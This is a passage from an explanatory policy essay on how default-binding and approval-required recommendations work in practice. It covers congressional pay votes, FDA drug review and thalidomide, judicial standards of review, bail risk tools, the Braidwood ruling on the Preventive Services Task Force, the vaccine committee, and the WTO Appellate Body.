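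This time the public was paying attention. A Gallup poll found 82 per cent of Americans against the rise and 15 per cent for it, according to Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1989). Radio hosts asked listeners to protest by mailing tea bags, in memory of the Boston Tea Party. More than 80,000 had reached a taxpayers' group in Washington by the day of the vote, according to Los Angeles Times' *Tea-Bag Protest Hits Federal Pay Hike*. On 7 February the Senate voted 94 to 6 to join the House in rejecting the rise. President Bush had supported the rise but signed the rejection the same day. In his *Statement on Signing the Bill Rescinding Proposed Increases* (1989), he praised members for taking recorded votes and mentioned public concern about the process.

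In terms of the cost-of-acting model, members had hoped that voters would blame them only for voting yes, but many voters blamed them for both the rise and the manoeuvre.

A law passed in November 1989 replaced this default with a recorded vote. It also introduced new ethics rules and gave members of the House a 25 per cent rise from January 1991, after the next election. Congress could therefore raise its pay openly when it sought a smaller rise and offered voters something in return. This weakens the argument that only a default could have overcome members' fear of voting.

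A law can make this kind of evasion harder by letting a few members force a recorded vote before the deadline. The base-closure law came close to this by stopping committees from holding back a resolution.

### When silence approved a drug

The American drug law of 1938 also had a review window, but inaction favoured the applicant rather than an expert body. If the experts at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not act in that time, the company could sell its drug.

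In June 1938, Congress passed a law requiring a company to submit evidence that a new drug was safe (U.S. Congress, 1938). The application took effect on the sixtieth day after filing unless the government acted. The government could postpone that date in writing, but not beyond 180 days after filing. It could also refuse the application after offering the company a hearing. Frances Kelsey, a pharmacologist who joined the FDA in 1960, recalled that at least one drug had reached the market because the sixtieth day had passed, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Woman Who Stood Between America and Epidemic Birth Defects*.

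In September 1960 Richardson-Merrell applied to the FDA to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe and often prescribed for morning sickness. Frances Kelsey's supervisors gave it to her as her second application because they expected it to be easy, according to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026). She found gaps in the animal studies and human trials, and no proper examination of long-term safety. Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?* reports that she declared the application incomplete, instead of approving or refusing it, and that this gave the FDA another 60 days.

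The company sent more material, and Kelsey asked for more evidence. The FDA historian John Swann told WTOP that the clock restarted several times (*She stood between a dangerous drug and a generation of American babies*, 2024). The 1938 law's section on new drugs did not mention restarts. In effect, the FDA treated each fuller version as a new filing, so a review limited to 180 days could last 14 months. Kelsey and a few colleagues held thalidomide back until November 1961, according to UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe*. By then its effects on unborn children were becoming clear. The drug harmed an estimated 10,000 or more children in 46 countries.

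The 1938 law allowed the government to refuse a drug if the company's tests were inadequate, so Kelsey did not have to prove that thalidomide was dangerous. The default and the burden of proof are separate choices. In this case the drug would be approved if the government did not act, but putting the burden of proof on the company made up for that default. It did so only because Kelsey read the file closely and objected in time. She was new and had few other applications, and a reviewer with 50 might have missed the 60-day deadline.

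Congress changed the default in October 1962, three months after American newspapers reported Kelsey's role. A company could no longer sell a new drug without the government's approval. The government had 180 days to approve the application or offer the company a hearing, but missing that deadline no longer put the drug on the market. The law does not explain the change, but the thalidomide case supplies an obvious reason, since the old rule would have put the drug on sale if Kelsey had been slow.

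Requiring approval also carries a risk. An overworked FDA could let a dangerous drug through under the 1938 rule, and could keep a useful one from patients under the 1962 rule. Officials are likely to hear more about the first mistake than the second, because patients injured by a drug can usually be identified, while those who would have benefited from a delayed one often cannot.

### How long a window should be

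A longer window gives the reviewer a better chance of catching a bad recommendation, but it also delays the good ones. Suppose 5 per cent of recommendations are bad, each bad one that takes effect does 1,000 units of harm, and each day of waiting does 1 unit of harm per recommendation on average. If extending the window from 30 to 40 days raises the chance of catching a bad one from 60 to 90 per cent, it prevents 15 units of harm per recommendation and causes 10. If extending it again to 50 days raises the chance only to 95 per cent, that prevents another 2.5 units and causes another 10, so 40 days is the best of the three lengths.

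How long a competent review takes depends on the question and on how many others arrive with it. Members of Congress could understand a pay rise in an afternoon, so 30 days was ample. Sixty days was too short for thalidomide because the necessary studies did not exist. Reviewers should be able to pause the deadline when they need new evidence. If they are just overloaded, they need more staff or fewer files.

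Waiting does more harm when the recommendation would relieve a continuing harm, such as an unnecessary day in prison, or when the subject changes quickly, as with AI models awaiting release. It does less harm if people need the time to prepare anyway. Insurers, for example, have at least a year before they must cover a service that the Preventive Services Task Force newly recommends. A long window also does less harm if the decision-maker can approve early, because simple cases need not wait for the last day.

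The people who control a delay often don't suffer from it. India's government loses little by leaving a judicial nominee waiting, while the nominee's career and the court's work are on hold. A deadline helps in such cases only if missing it has a consequence. When a company has submitted a poor application, it makes more sense to stop the clock, because the company bears the delay and can end it by supplying the missing evidence.

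The power to restart the clock also needs limits, or a reviewer can block an application indefinitely by repeatedly asking for more studies. The law could require the reviewer to list everything missing in a single written notice, and allow a second restart only for problems that the new material reveals. Under such a rule, Kelsey could still have held back thalidomide if Richardson-Merrell's replies left the original gaps unfilled or raised new doubts. Otherwise, she would have had to refuse the application openly and offer the company a hearing.

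## When a judge reviews the recommendation

A judge reviewing a recommendation usually hears from the people it affects and has to explain the result, whereas an official or a legislature can often review one without hearing from anyone else. The law also sets how wrong a recommendation must be before the judge may change it, a rule lawyers call the standard of review.

A judge reviewing a recommendation *de novo* decides the question as if nobody had answered it before. Under review for clear error, the judge accepts the recommendation unless firmly convinced that it is mistaken, even if the judge would have decided differently.

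Suppose a disciplinary board recommends suspending a lawyer for 12 months, and courts have imposed between six and 18 months in similar cases. A judge who prefers six months will impose six when reviewing the recommendation afresh, but will leave the 12 months in place when reviewing it only for clear error. If no court had ever imposed more than 60 days for the same conduct, the judge could shorten the suspension under either standard.

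In court, the parties' silence is also usually better evidence of agreement than a governor's silence, since a governor who lets a deadline pass may not have read the recommendation. A lawyer facing suspension has a strong reason to read the board's report, so if neither the lawyer nor the prosecutor objects, both have probably accepted it. That inference is much weaker when the lawyer has stopped answering letters.

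### Lawyers' discipline in the District of Columbia

The District's highest local court, the D.C. Court of Appeals, disciplines lawyers on the recommendation of a Board on Professional Responsibility. The court appoints the Board's nine members, seven of them lawyers. D.C. Bar's *Rule XI. Disciplinary Proceedings* sets out the steps:

1. A hearing committee of two lawyers and one member of the public hears the evidence and has 120 days to report to the Board.
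2. The Board can adopt or change the committee's recommendation, send the case back or dismiss it. If it favours a serious sanction, it sends a report to the court.
3. The lawyer and the prosecutor each have 20 days to file exceptions, meaning formal objections. The court can allow up to 20 days more.
4. If neither files any, the court "will enter an order imposing the discipline recommended by the Board".

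The sanction therefore still needs a court order, but the rule gives the judges almost nothing to decide. They always consider a case themselves when the Board wants a lawyer to prove fitness before returning to practice.

When someone objects, the court must still accept the Board's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them, meaning enough evidence to satisfy a reasonable person. It must also adopt the recommended sanction unless that sanction would be out of line with comparable cases or otherwise unwarranted.

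A serious recommendation can take effect before the court's final order. If the Board recommends disbarment, the court gives the lawyer 30 days to show why it should not suspend them in the meantime. To avoid suspension, the lawyer must show a substantial likelihood of winning on the exceptions, so a lawyer who files no exceptions is suspended at this stage.

In *In re Waldeck* (2024), the D.C. Court of Appeals disbarred a lawyer for reckless misappropriation. The court had suspended the lawyer the previous August. The lawyer filed no exceptions, but the judges still noticed that the Board's report listed a violation that the hearing committee had rejected.

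In another uncontested case, the D.C. Court of Appeals (2018) quoted its earlier statement that its deferential review "becomes even more deferential" when nobody files exceptions. The lawyer in that case had not taken part at any stage, so the silence was poor evidence of agreement. The rules compensate for this earlier in the process. If a lawyer never answers the charges, the prosecutor must still prove them by clear and convincing evidence, and the lawyer has 30 days after the committee reports to ask it to reopen the case for good cause.

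The D.C. Board on Professional Responsibility sent the court 19 reports in the year to July 2025, ten of them in contested cases, according to its *Annual Report of the Board on Professional Responsibility*. The report does not give the share that the court adopted, but Pennsylvania's Disciplinary Board publishes that figure for its own state. Pennsylvania's supreme court followed the board in all 13 matters it decided in 2023 (*Disciplinary Board Publishes 2023 Annual Report*) and in ten of 12 in 2025 (*Disciplinary Board Issues 2025 Annual Report*). The numbers are small and include cases of lawyers asking to return to practice. But Pennsylvania's court reviews discipline afresh, so a court can evidently accept most of a board's recommendations without applying a deferential standard.

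### Magistrate judges' reports

American federal trial courts have two kinds of judge. District judges need Senate confirmation and serve for life, while magistrate judges are chosen by merit selection and serve renewable eight-year terms (McCabe 2014, *A Guide to the Federal Magistrate Judges System*). Boyd (2016), in *The Comparative Outputs of Magistrate Judges*, found that magistrate judges had some role in as many as 67 per cent of the civil cases studied.

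A magistrate judge can decide most matters that arise before trial, such as which documents each side must hand over. On a motion that could end the case, the magistrate judge can generally only propose findings and recommend a result, according to a JD Supra outline of the law. The parties then have 14 days to object in writing. If one does, a district judge must decide the disputed parts afresh, and can adopt, change or reject the report, or send it back.

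In an Arizona prisoner's 2023 case before the U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona, the magistrate judge filed a report on 23 May, the prisoner objected on 31 May and the other side replied on 14 June. The district judge reviewed the record afresh, found no merit in the objections and adopted the report. The order quotes an appeals court that saw "no reason to infer abdication from adoption". That is fair, because a correct report should survive careful review, but a careless judge could write the same order. Under a 1980 Supreme Court ruling, the judge does not have to hear the witnesses again.

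If nobody objects, the law does not require the district judge to decide the matter afresh, though judges commonly check the report for clear error. In *Thomas v. Arn* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed appeals courts to hold that a party who fails to object gives up the right to appeal on that point. The district judge must still enter an order, and the 14-day limit does not apply to the judge. In the terms used here, a magistrate judge's report is an approval-required recommendation, but it comes close to being binding by default because parties who stay silent lose most of their power to resist it.

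A magistrate judge's orders on procedural matters are different because they take effect unless the district judge finds them clearly wrong or contrary to law. Criminal Legal News' *Federal Habeas Corpus* warns prisoners that the 14 days to object run separately for each of these orders. A prisoner who waits until the final report to object to them will be too late.

Objections to the reports usually fail. District judges in Delaware ruled on objections in patent cases 56 times in 2021 and upheld them eight times, or 14 per cent, according to IP/DE's *Another Bite at the Apple* (2022). Judges probably reject a smaller share of all reports, because this count excludes those that nobody challenged. District judges who had been magistrate judges rejected reports less often than their colleagues did.

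The same blog quotes the Delaware court's chief judge, Colm Connolly, complaining that sending a motion to a magistrate judge "inevitably results in objections" that a district judge must then review afresh. Patent cases are often worth so much money that losing parties will object even with a one-in-seven chance of success. Referring a motion saves the district judge a lot of work when the parties accept the report, but can increase the total work when they object.

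### Initial decisions and recommended decisions

Many American agencies hold trial-like hearings before an administrative law judge, who works for the agency but has some protection from its control. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, the judge's ruling can be an initial decision or a recommended decision. An initial decision becomes the agency's own decision unless, within a set time, a party appeals to the agency's leaders or the leaders choose to review it. If the ruling is a recommended decision, the leaders must make the final decision themselves.

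At the International Trade Commission, whose patent bans go to the President for review, an administrative law judge first decides whether a company has broken the law. This ruling becomes the Commission's own after 60 days unless at least one commissioner votes to review it. The judge also recommends a remedy, but the Commission must decide on that itself.

The division makes sense because infringement and remedy require different knowledge. The administrative law judge has heard the witnesses and is well placed to decide whether a product infringes a patent. The remedy depends partly on how a ban would affect consumers and competing producers, which the Commission must weigh under the statute.

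The name of a decision doesn't reliably show whether it can become binding by default. An administrative law judge at the National Labor Relations Board, which hears complaints against employers and unions, issues what the law calls a recommended order, but it becomes the Board's order if nobody files exceptions in time.

In principle, an agency reviewing an initial decision has the same powers as if it were deciding first. In practice, its own judge's findings constrain it, because the Supreme Court held in *Universal Camera* (1951) that courts reviewing an agency must consider those findings even when the agency has rejected them. An agency that disbelieves a witness its judge believed therefore has to explain why or risk losing in court.

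### When the sentencing guidelines became advisory

The largest test of changing a recommendation's legal force came in January 2005, when federal judges no longer had to sentence within the range set by the guidelines. Until then, they could depart from that range only if a case had features that the Sentencing Commission had not adequately considered. Congress can stop changes to the guidelines before they take effect, but a judge decides how to apply the guidelines to each defendant.

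Freddie Booker's case shows how much could depend on the calculation. A jury convicted him of dealing in crack, based on evidence of 92.5 grams. The range for that amount was 210 to 262 months. The judge then found it more likely than not that Booker had dealt in a further 566 grams and had obstructed justice. Those findings raised the range to between 360 months and life, and the judge sentenced him to 360 months.

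In *United States v. Booker*, the Supreme Court held that mandatory federal sentencing guidelines violated the right to a jury trial because they let a judge's own findings raise the maximum sentence. A different majority of justices remedied this by making the guidelines advisory. Judges must still calculate the range, consider it and explain any sentence outside it. English judges have less freedom, since they must follow the Sentencing Council's guidelines unless doing so would be contrary to the interests of justice.

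In the year or so before the dispute over the guidelines reached the Supreme Court, judges sentenced about 72 per cent of defendants within the guideline range. In the year after *Booker* the share was about 62 per cent, according to the Sentencing Commission's 2006 report on the ruling. By 2022 it had fallen to about 42 per cent.

Judges reject the guidelines less often than these figures suggest, because prosecutors request many of the lower sentences, often to reward defendants who helped them. In the first year after *Booker*, 86 per cent of sentences were either within the guideline range or below it at the government's request. In the other 14 per cent, judges went outside the range on their own initiative.

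The 72 per cent figure is also an unusually high starting point. In 2003 Congress told appeals courts to review departures from the guidelines afresh, which made trial judges' departures easier to overturn. *Booker* struck down that rule along with the binding force of the guidelines. In *Gall v. United States* (2007), the Court told appeals judges to defer to the trial judge's choice of sentence, whether inside or outside the range. In *Kimbrough v. United States* (2007), it let trial judges depart because they disagreed with the guidelines' treatment of crack cocaine. The fall since 2005 thus reflects weaker review by higher courts as well as the guidelines' loss of binding force.

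The guidelines' main purpose was to make sentences depend less on which judge a defendant got. In *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity* (1999), James Anderson, Jeffrey Kling and Kate Stith found that the guidelines had some success, estimating that the typical difference between two judges' average sentences fell from 17 per cent just before the guidelines to 11 per cent in the early years under them.

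Ryan Scott, a law professor, looked for the reverse effect in *Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparity After Booker* (2010). Scott studied more than 2,200 cases from the federal court in Boston, which assigned cases to its ten judges at random. Each judge should therefore have received a similar mix of cases, so lasting differences in their average sentences must come mainly from the judges. Scott found that the judge's influence on sentence length had roughly doubled since the guidelines became advisory. Some judges went below the guideline range about as often as before, one of them in only 16 per cent of cases, while others did so three or four times as often, in up to 53 per cent of cases.

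Ten judges in one city may not be typical. Crystal Yang, an economist and lawyer, used national data on several hundred thousand defendants for *Have Interjudge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?* (2014). Before *Booker*, a defendant who was assigned a judge one standard deviation harsher than average (noticeably but not extremely harsh) received 2.8 months more in prison. After *Gall* and *Kimbrough*, the difference was 5.9 months, again about double.

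The Sentencing Commission's public data leave out the judge's name, so Yang had to match them with other court records. Wrong matches would mix the cases of harsh and lenient judges and make the judges look more alike, so they are unlikely to have created the increase in differences between judges. The finding depends more on whether courts assigned cases at random and whether Yang's method separated harsh judges from those who happened to get more serious cases. The Commission's own comparison of judges, published in 2019, also found that differences had grown in most of the 30 cities it covered.

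Prosecutors also influence sentences, because they choose the charges and some charges carry a minimum sentence that the judge cannot go below. Sonja Starr and Marit Rehavi stressed this in *Mandatory Sentencing and Racial Disparity* (2013), which dealt with a related dispute over whether *Booker* had widened racial gaps in sentencing. They criticised earlier studies for treating the guideline range as a neutral starting point, when it partly reflects the prosecutor's choices, and for comparing long periods in which much else had changed. When they looked at the months around the ruling, they found no evidence that it had widened the gap. Their criticism applies less to comparisons of judges in the same courthouse, because those judges deal with the same prosecutors.

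Both sides of the argument over binding guidelines can use these results. Defenders can point out that chance now plays a larger part in a defendant's sentence. Critics can answer that the earlier uniformity included Booker's 30-year sentence and a 100-to-1 crack ratio that applied to everyone equally. The studies measure how consistent sentences are, and consistent sentences can still be bad if the recommendations behind them are bad.

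### Kentucky's presumption of release

In June 2011, a Kentucky law made release without payment the recommended outcome for defendants awaiting trial if a scoring tool rated them low or moderate risk. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a reason. The tool added up points for facts such as a missed court date or an earlier conviction, and legislators decided what to recommend for each risk level. No expert board considered the cases. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides*, scores of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high.

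A court employee phoned the judge within 24 hours of the arrest and described the defendant and the alleged offence, and the judge decided in a few minutes. Judges could already ask for the risk level before the law, so the law mostly changed the recommendation rather than the information available to them. Albright (2025) used this in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* to isolate the effect of the recommendation in about 131,000 decisions made between March 2011 and June 2013.

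Before the law took effect, judges released 31 per cent of low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money. Afterwards, that share rose by 15 percentage points relative to the share for high-risk defendants, for whom the law recommended nothing. The recommendation increased lenient decisions by about half, but judges still departed from it in more than half of the cases it covered.

Some of the rise might have come from judges who had ignored the risk level until the law required them to consider it. To check, Albright looked at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. Defendants just below this boundary were more likely to get lenient bail than those just above it, by 7.9 percentage points before the law and 9.9 after. If the label mattered equally to every judge who heard it, judges were already using it in about 80 per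 cent of cases before the law. After correcting for the other cases, Albright found that the recommendation raised lenient bail by 4.6 to 6.2 points for defendants near the high-risk boundary. This was a rise of 30 to 40 per cent, since 16 per cent of defendants just over that boundary received lenient bail.

Megan Stevenson, an economist and law professor, found in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) that the law clearly changed how judges set bail but only slightly increased the number of people released. The changes faded as judges returned to their old habits. A policy brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) similarly found little or no effect on incarceration in Kentucky and Virginia. It also found that individual judges differed greatly in how closely they followed the recommendations.

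These findings are compatible. Albright measured whether judges required money bail, while Stevenson also measured who left jail. Some defendants can pay bail, so dropping the requirement does not always free someone who would otherwise have stayed in jail. Albright's data also end two years after the law took effect, too early to capture all of the later decline in its effects.

Kentucky later released some people arrested for low-level offences automatically, without asking a judge. *No Money Bail, No Problems* (Albright 2025) found that this cut the total time arrested people spent in detention by 43 per cent. Missed court dates rose by 3.3 percentage points, while the rise in new arrests was too small to distinguish from chance. The two programmes covered different defendants, so their results are not directly comparable, but they suggest that judges' overrides had kept the 2011 law from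 achieving much of what legislators wanted.

### What makes judges depart

A judge's best reason to depart from a recommendation is information that the recommender did not have. Kentucky's tool could not account for a threat the defendant had made that morning, but a judge could hear about it on the phone. In lawyers' discipline, the recommending side has the better information, because the hearing committee has watched the witnesses and the appeals judges have only a written record. This helps explain why the D.C. court defers to its Board on the facts.

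Having more information does not guarantee a better decision. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022) found that 90 per cent of the bail judges they studied did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it, and that most did no better than they would have by choosing at random. The other 10 per cent are worth studying, because their overrides may show what the algorithm is missing.

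Judges can also follow a wrong recommendation, so it can do harm even when they are free to reject it. Albright cites work on sentencing guidelines by Shawn Bushway, Emily Owens and Anne Morrison Piehl, which used mistakes in calculating the recommended sentence. When a mistake made the recommendation too high or too low, judges' sentences moved in the same direction.

Requiring judges to give reasons should discourage weak overrides, but whether it does depends on what counts as a reason. In Kentucky a judge could satisfy the rule by saying "flight risk" on the phone. Federal judges must give a fuller explanation for a sentence outside the sentencing guidelines, yet they have imposed such sentences more often since appeals courts became more deferential. A duty to explain probably has little effect unless someone can reject a poor explanation. Even then, it may not make decisions consistent.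 According to *Judging Risk*, an article by Brandon Garrett and John Monahan, judges in Harris County, Texas, departed from release recommendations as much as 66 per cent of the time, and a federal judge found their bail decisions arbitrary in practice.

Blame is harder to measure. As with drug approvals, one kind of mistake is easier to see, in this case releasing someone who commits a new crime. Albright argues that a recommendation to release offsets this, because the judge can say that release was recommended under the law. The main evidence comes from defendants with no risk factors who faced only minor charges. Judges already knew they were low risk, so the recommendation added no information, but the share receiving lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66 per cent.

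That rules out new information as the explanation, but does not prove that blame was the cause. Judges may have felt they ought to follow a recommendation the legislature had written into law, or have preferred to avoid even a brief objection. Albright's evidence for the role of blame is mostly anecdotal and includes reports that New York judges routinely said they were releasing people only because the law forced them to.

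If blame does matter, a recommendation to detain should make release riskier for the judge. After a man freed on low bail committed a lethal crime, Milwaukee's district attorney faced calls for removal, partly because the bail did not fit the man's risk assessment. A system that recommends release for some defendants and detention for others could therefore make judges more lenient with the first group and harsher with the second, even if it gave judges no new information.

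## Control over the body: appointments, removals and changes in the law

A decision-maker who objects to many of a body's recommendations may find it easier to control the body than to contest each recommendation. They might appoint sympathetic members, dismiss current ones, leave seats empty, postpone meetings or ask the legislature to change the law.

Suppose a minister expects ten recommendations over a term and believes each would do 2 units of harm. Overriding any one of them would be a burden equivalent to 3 units, so the minister lets all ten take effect, for a total harm of 20. If replacing the members would be a burden of 15 and the new members would make none of those recommendations, the minister does better to replace them. The override rate is then zero, even though the minister has prevented all ten recommendations.

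Replacing members may also produce recommendations that the minister wants, which a veto cannot do. These then take effect by default, like any others.

### The Braidwood case

The US Preventive Services Task Force was purely advisory from 1984 until 2010, when the Affordable Care Act made most private insurers cover the services it grades A or B without charging patients. That change raised a constitutional question, because a department can choose its advisers as it likes, but the Constitution limits who may appoint people with significant legal authority.

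Under the Appointments Clause, the President nominates principal officers, such as cabinet secretaries, and the Senate confirms them. Congress can let the head of a department appoint inferior officers without presidential nomination or Senate confirmation. The Senate had never confirmed the Task Force's 16 members, so their appointments were valid only if the members were inferior officers.

Braidwood Management, a health and wellness business that insures about 70 employees, sued along with others who objected to the coverage rules. A federal appeals court agreed that the members were principal officers. It relied on a clause from 2010 that requires members to be "independent and, to the extent practicable, not subject to political pressure". The court thought nobody could meet that description while answering to a political appointee.

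The Supreme Court reversed that ruling by six votes to three on 27 June 2025, in *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management, Inc.* The majority opinion rests partly on the health secretary's power to dismiss Task Force members. The secretary appoints the members and no statute protects them from dismissal, so the secretary can remove them at will. During the year or more before insurers must cover a newly graded service, the secretary can ask the Task Force to withdraw the grade, replace any members who refuse, and ask the new members to withdraw it.

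The secretary can also review the Task Force's recommendations directly. Insurers must cover a service only if its grade is "in effect", and the secretary supervises the part of the department that houses the Task Force. The majority concluded that the secretary can declare that a grade is not in effect. It added that the secretary could issue a regulation under which no grade counts until he or she approves it. A secretary could therefore require approval for recommendations that would otherwise bind by default, without asking Congress.

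The majority read the independence clause narrowly, as mainly barring members from acting for the universities, hospitals and professional associations they came from. At most, in its view, the clause let members form their own view before the secretary reviewed it. The challengers also pointed out that the secretary could not order the Task Force to award an A or B. The majority replied that he could sometimes get the same result by replacing members, and that insurers can do as they choose without such a grade.

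The justices still had to find a law that let the secretary appoint members. A 1999 statute lets the director of a health research agency "convene" the Task Force. The majority decided that convening included appointing, and that a 1966 reorganisation plan had passed the director's powers up to the secretary. Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by Justices Samuel Alito and Neil Gorsuch, thought that "convene" meant only to call together. They argued that two vague laws passed decades apart could not override the Constitution's normal rule of Senate confirmation.

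The dissenters have a fair point about the statutes because, as the Congressional Research Service notes, the majority's reading fits poorly with the usual principle that a specific law prevails over a general one. But if the dissenters had won, every member's appointment would have been invalid, and the coverage rules based on the grades they issued would have been open to challenge.

Patients' groups had wanted the government to win, and the ruling preserved the coverage rules. It did so because the secretary can dismiss the Task Force's experts and block their work, so the powers that make the rules lawful also let the secretary control the Task Force. Until the lawsuit, officials had generally treated the Task Force as independent. The Congressional Research Service found no public report of anyone ever removing a member, and new coverage duties had generally begun a year after each recommendation.

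### The Task Force after the ruling

Less than two weeks after the ruling, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), under Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., postponed the Task Force's July meeting. The November meeting fell during a government shutdown, and HHS postponed the March 2026 meeting without explanation, according to the Los Angeles Times opinion article *Pink ribbons won’t keep mammograms free. Here's what will* (2026).

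Five members' terms ended in December 2025, and Kennedy did not fill their seats. In April 2026 he invited nominations and encouraged specialists such as cardiologists and radiologists to apply, although the Task Force had traditionally consisted mainly of primary care doctors. By then the Task Force could not advance its work on autism screening, chronic kidney disease and medicines to prevent breast cancer, according to Luhby's CNN report, *RFK Jr. wants to add specialists to preventive care panel* (2026).

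In May Kennedy dismissed the chair, John Wong, and the vice chair, Esa Davis, who would normally have helped to vet the candidates. This left half of the seats empty. In his letters, Kennedy wrote of avoiding "uncertainty that could jeopardize the validity of future Task Force actions" but did not explain the risk (Luhby, 2026, *RFK Jr. terminates heads of preventive services task force amid overhaul*). According to documents described in Becker's Hospital Review's *RFK Jr. ousts 2 preventive services task force leads*, the reason for the dismissals was new governance procedures, not poor performance, and both doctors could reapply.

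On 17 September Kennedy filled all eight seats (HHS, *Secretary Kennedy Announces New Appointments to U.S. Preventive Services Task Force*, 2026). Seventeen senators asked how he had chosen the new members, noting that the nomination period had shrunk from about a year to a month.

Kennedy defends the overhaul by saying the Task Force had been "lackadaisical" and neglected its job. He has also said it should meet more than three times a year. His critics reply that he was responsible for some of the missed meetings. They also think generalists are better at judging whether a test does healthy people more good than harm. Stein (2026), in *Doctors raise concerns about views and experience of members on federal task force*, reports a fear that specialists will recommend too many mammograms and colonoscopies, leading to false alarms and needless biopsies. If the critics are right, the new members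 may expand what insurers must cover, which Kennedy could not have done with a veto.

The Task Force met on 19 and 20 November 2026, its first meeting in more than 18 months according to The Cancer Letter's *USPSTF convenes first meeting in over a year* (2026). The most detailed account is AcademyHealth's *The USPSTF Defended Its Purpose. The Fight Is Around It* (2026). AcademyHealth is an association of health researchers whose president, Aaron Carroll, has been one of the most quoted critics of the overhaul, so its praise for parts of the meeting carries some weight. It found that members asked rigorous questions about benefit and harm, and it welcomed the decision to livestream much of the meeting.

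Its complaints concern what officials did around the meeting. Citing The Washington Post, it reports that some members accused HHS officials of editing the recommendation on cervical cancer screening, including by removing references to race and ethnicity. Members asked to send the text out for public comment again, but officials told them that the changes were only editorial. Outsiders can't judge whether that is true without both versions. Agency staff also chose three outside experts to open the second day, all of whom had advised drug companies. None of their talks came with the independent evidence review that the Task Force normally uses.

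No public account describes Kennedy formally blocking a grade. He did not need to, because the panel could not issue new grades without meeting. Existing grades remained binding by default, so insurers still had to honour them throughout the 20 months without a meeting.

### The vaccine committee

Kennedy had already moved faster against the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, which recommends vaccines to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). In June 2025 he removed all 17 members and appointed his own, even though he could have stopped any of the committee's recommendations by having the CDC's director do nothing. Insurers must cover the vaccines the committee recommends, but only after the director adopts the recommendation.

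The new committee voted to weaken the recommendations for hepatitis B vaccination of newborns and for COVID-19 vaccines. Kennedy could have stopped unwelcome advice by not acting on it, but he needed new members to get advice that supported a change.

The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued, and on 16 March 2026 Judge Brian Murphy blocked 13 of the appointees and set aside the committee's votes, according to Cyprus Mail's *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* (2026). Murphy found that Kennedy had broken the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires advisory committees to have balanced membership, and had chosen "distinctly unqualified" people.

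Congress exempted the Task Force from that law, and the Supreme Court cited the exemption in *Braidwood* as evidence that the Task Force is more than an advisory body. The committee whose advice needs approval therefore has a legal safeguard against one-sided appointments that the more powerful Task Force lacks.

The government appealed only the block on appointments. At the hearing on 6 October, its lawyer argued that the order had left the committee without enough members to act. The court's chief judge, David Barron, complained that Murphy had not explained why the law allowed him to block the appointees. The medical groups' lawyer said the block protected public health.

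Defenders of Kennedy argue that new administrations often replace advisers. Malone and Malone point out in *ACIP Goes Back to Court* that President Biden's environment chief removed the members of two scientific committees in 2021 and that a court rejected a challenge to the new membership. Kennedy appointed Robert Malone, one of the two writers, to the vaccine committee. The precedent supports the power to replace a whole committee, but Murphy's main objection was to the people Kennedy chose.

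Protecting the committee's balance has left it inactive. According to Money Talks News' *RFK Jr.’s Vaccine Panel Is Frozen*, Kennedy has not seated replacements, although the CDC has opened nominations. In August 2026 the Food and Drug Administration approved a new type of flu vaccine for people aged 50 and over. Private insurers do not have to pay for it without a recommendation, and one 63-year-old man with asthma paid $40 for it.

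Someone who wants to delay a new benefit for a year may need to cancel only one meeting, because coverage duties start with a new insurance year. According to IBTimes UK's *Americans Could Face Years of Paying Out of Pocket for New Vaccines*, a recommendation in December 2026 would require plans that follow the calendar year to provide coverage from January 2028. If the recommendation came a month later, coverage could start in January 2029.

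### Appeals to a court with no judges

Since 1995, governments have been able to reject a WTO ruling only unanimously, so no single government can veto one. The United States could not get unanimous support for rejecting rulings it disliked, but it could block the appointment of the judges who made them. The WTO's Appellate Body has seven seats, and three judges hear each appeal. Governments fill the seats by consensus, so any one of them can prevent an appointment.

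Several US administrations have objected to the judges of the WTO Appellate Body. The Obama administration refused one judge a second term in 2016, and the Trump administration began blocking all new appointments the following year. On 10 December 2019 the terms of two of the last three judges ended, leaving too few to hear a new appeal. The United States alleges that the judges exceeded their mandate. It blocked the start of the selection process for the hundredth time on 25 September 2026, according to McLoone (2026), *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*.

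Trade lawyers use the term "appeal into the void" when a losing government leaves a ruling unresolved by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members. Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026) quotes the head of the WTO's legal division as counting 25 such appeals, four of them in the past year. As under GATT, not every government that can block a ruling does so, and many have chosen not to appeal so that their cases can move on to compliance.

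WTO head Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala calls it a "myth" that the dispute system has stopped working. Members have brought 55 new cases despite the paralysis, according to The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026). That is about eight a year, down from about 37 a year from 1995 to 1999, counting every formal request for consultations. Some of the fall came before 2019.

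As a substitute, a group of other members has agreed since 2020 to send appeals in disputes among themselves to arbitrators drawn at random from a pool of ten. Including Cambodia, the group has 62 members and covers 60.4 per cent of world trade, according to The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme*. The United States is not part of the group.

That gap matters to Brazil, which belongs to the group. On 24 November 2026, WTO members considered Brazil's request for a panel on additional US duties (WTO, *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States*, 2026). The duties followed investigations under Section 301, the US law that had led other governments to give up their veto over rulings. If Brazil wins, the United States can block the ruling by appealing to an Appellate Body that has no members to hear the case.

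### Boards that never had members

The Affordable Care Act also created the Independent Payment Advisory Board to control spending on Medicare, the health programme for older Americans. If Medicare's costs were projected to grow faster than a set target, the board would propose savings. The health secretary had to carry them out unless Congress replaced them with other savings of the same size or met a demanding threshold to waive the requirement.

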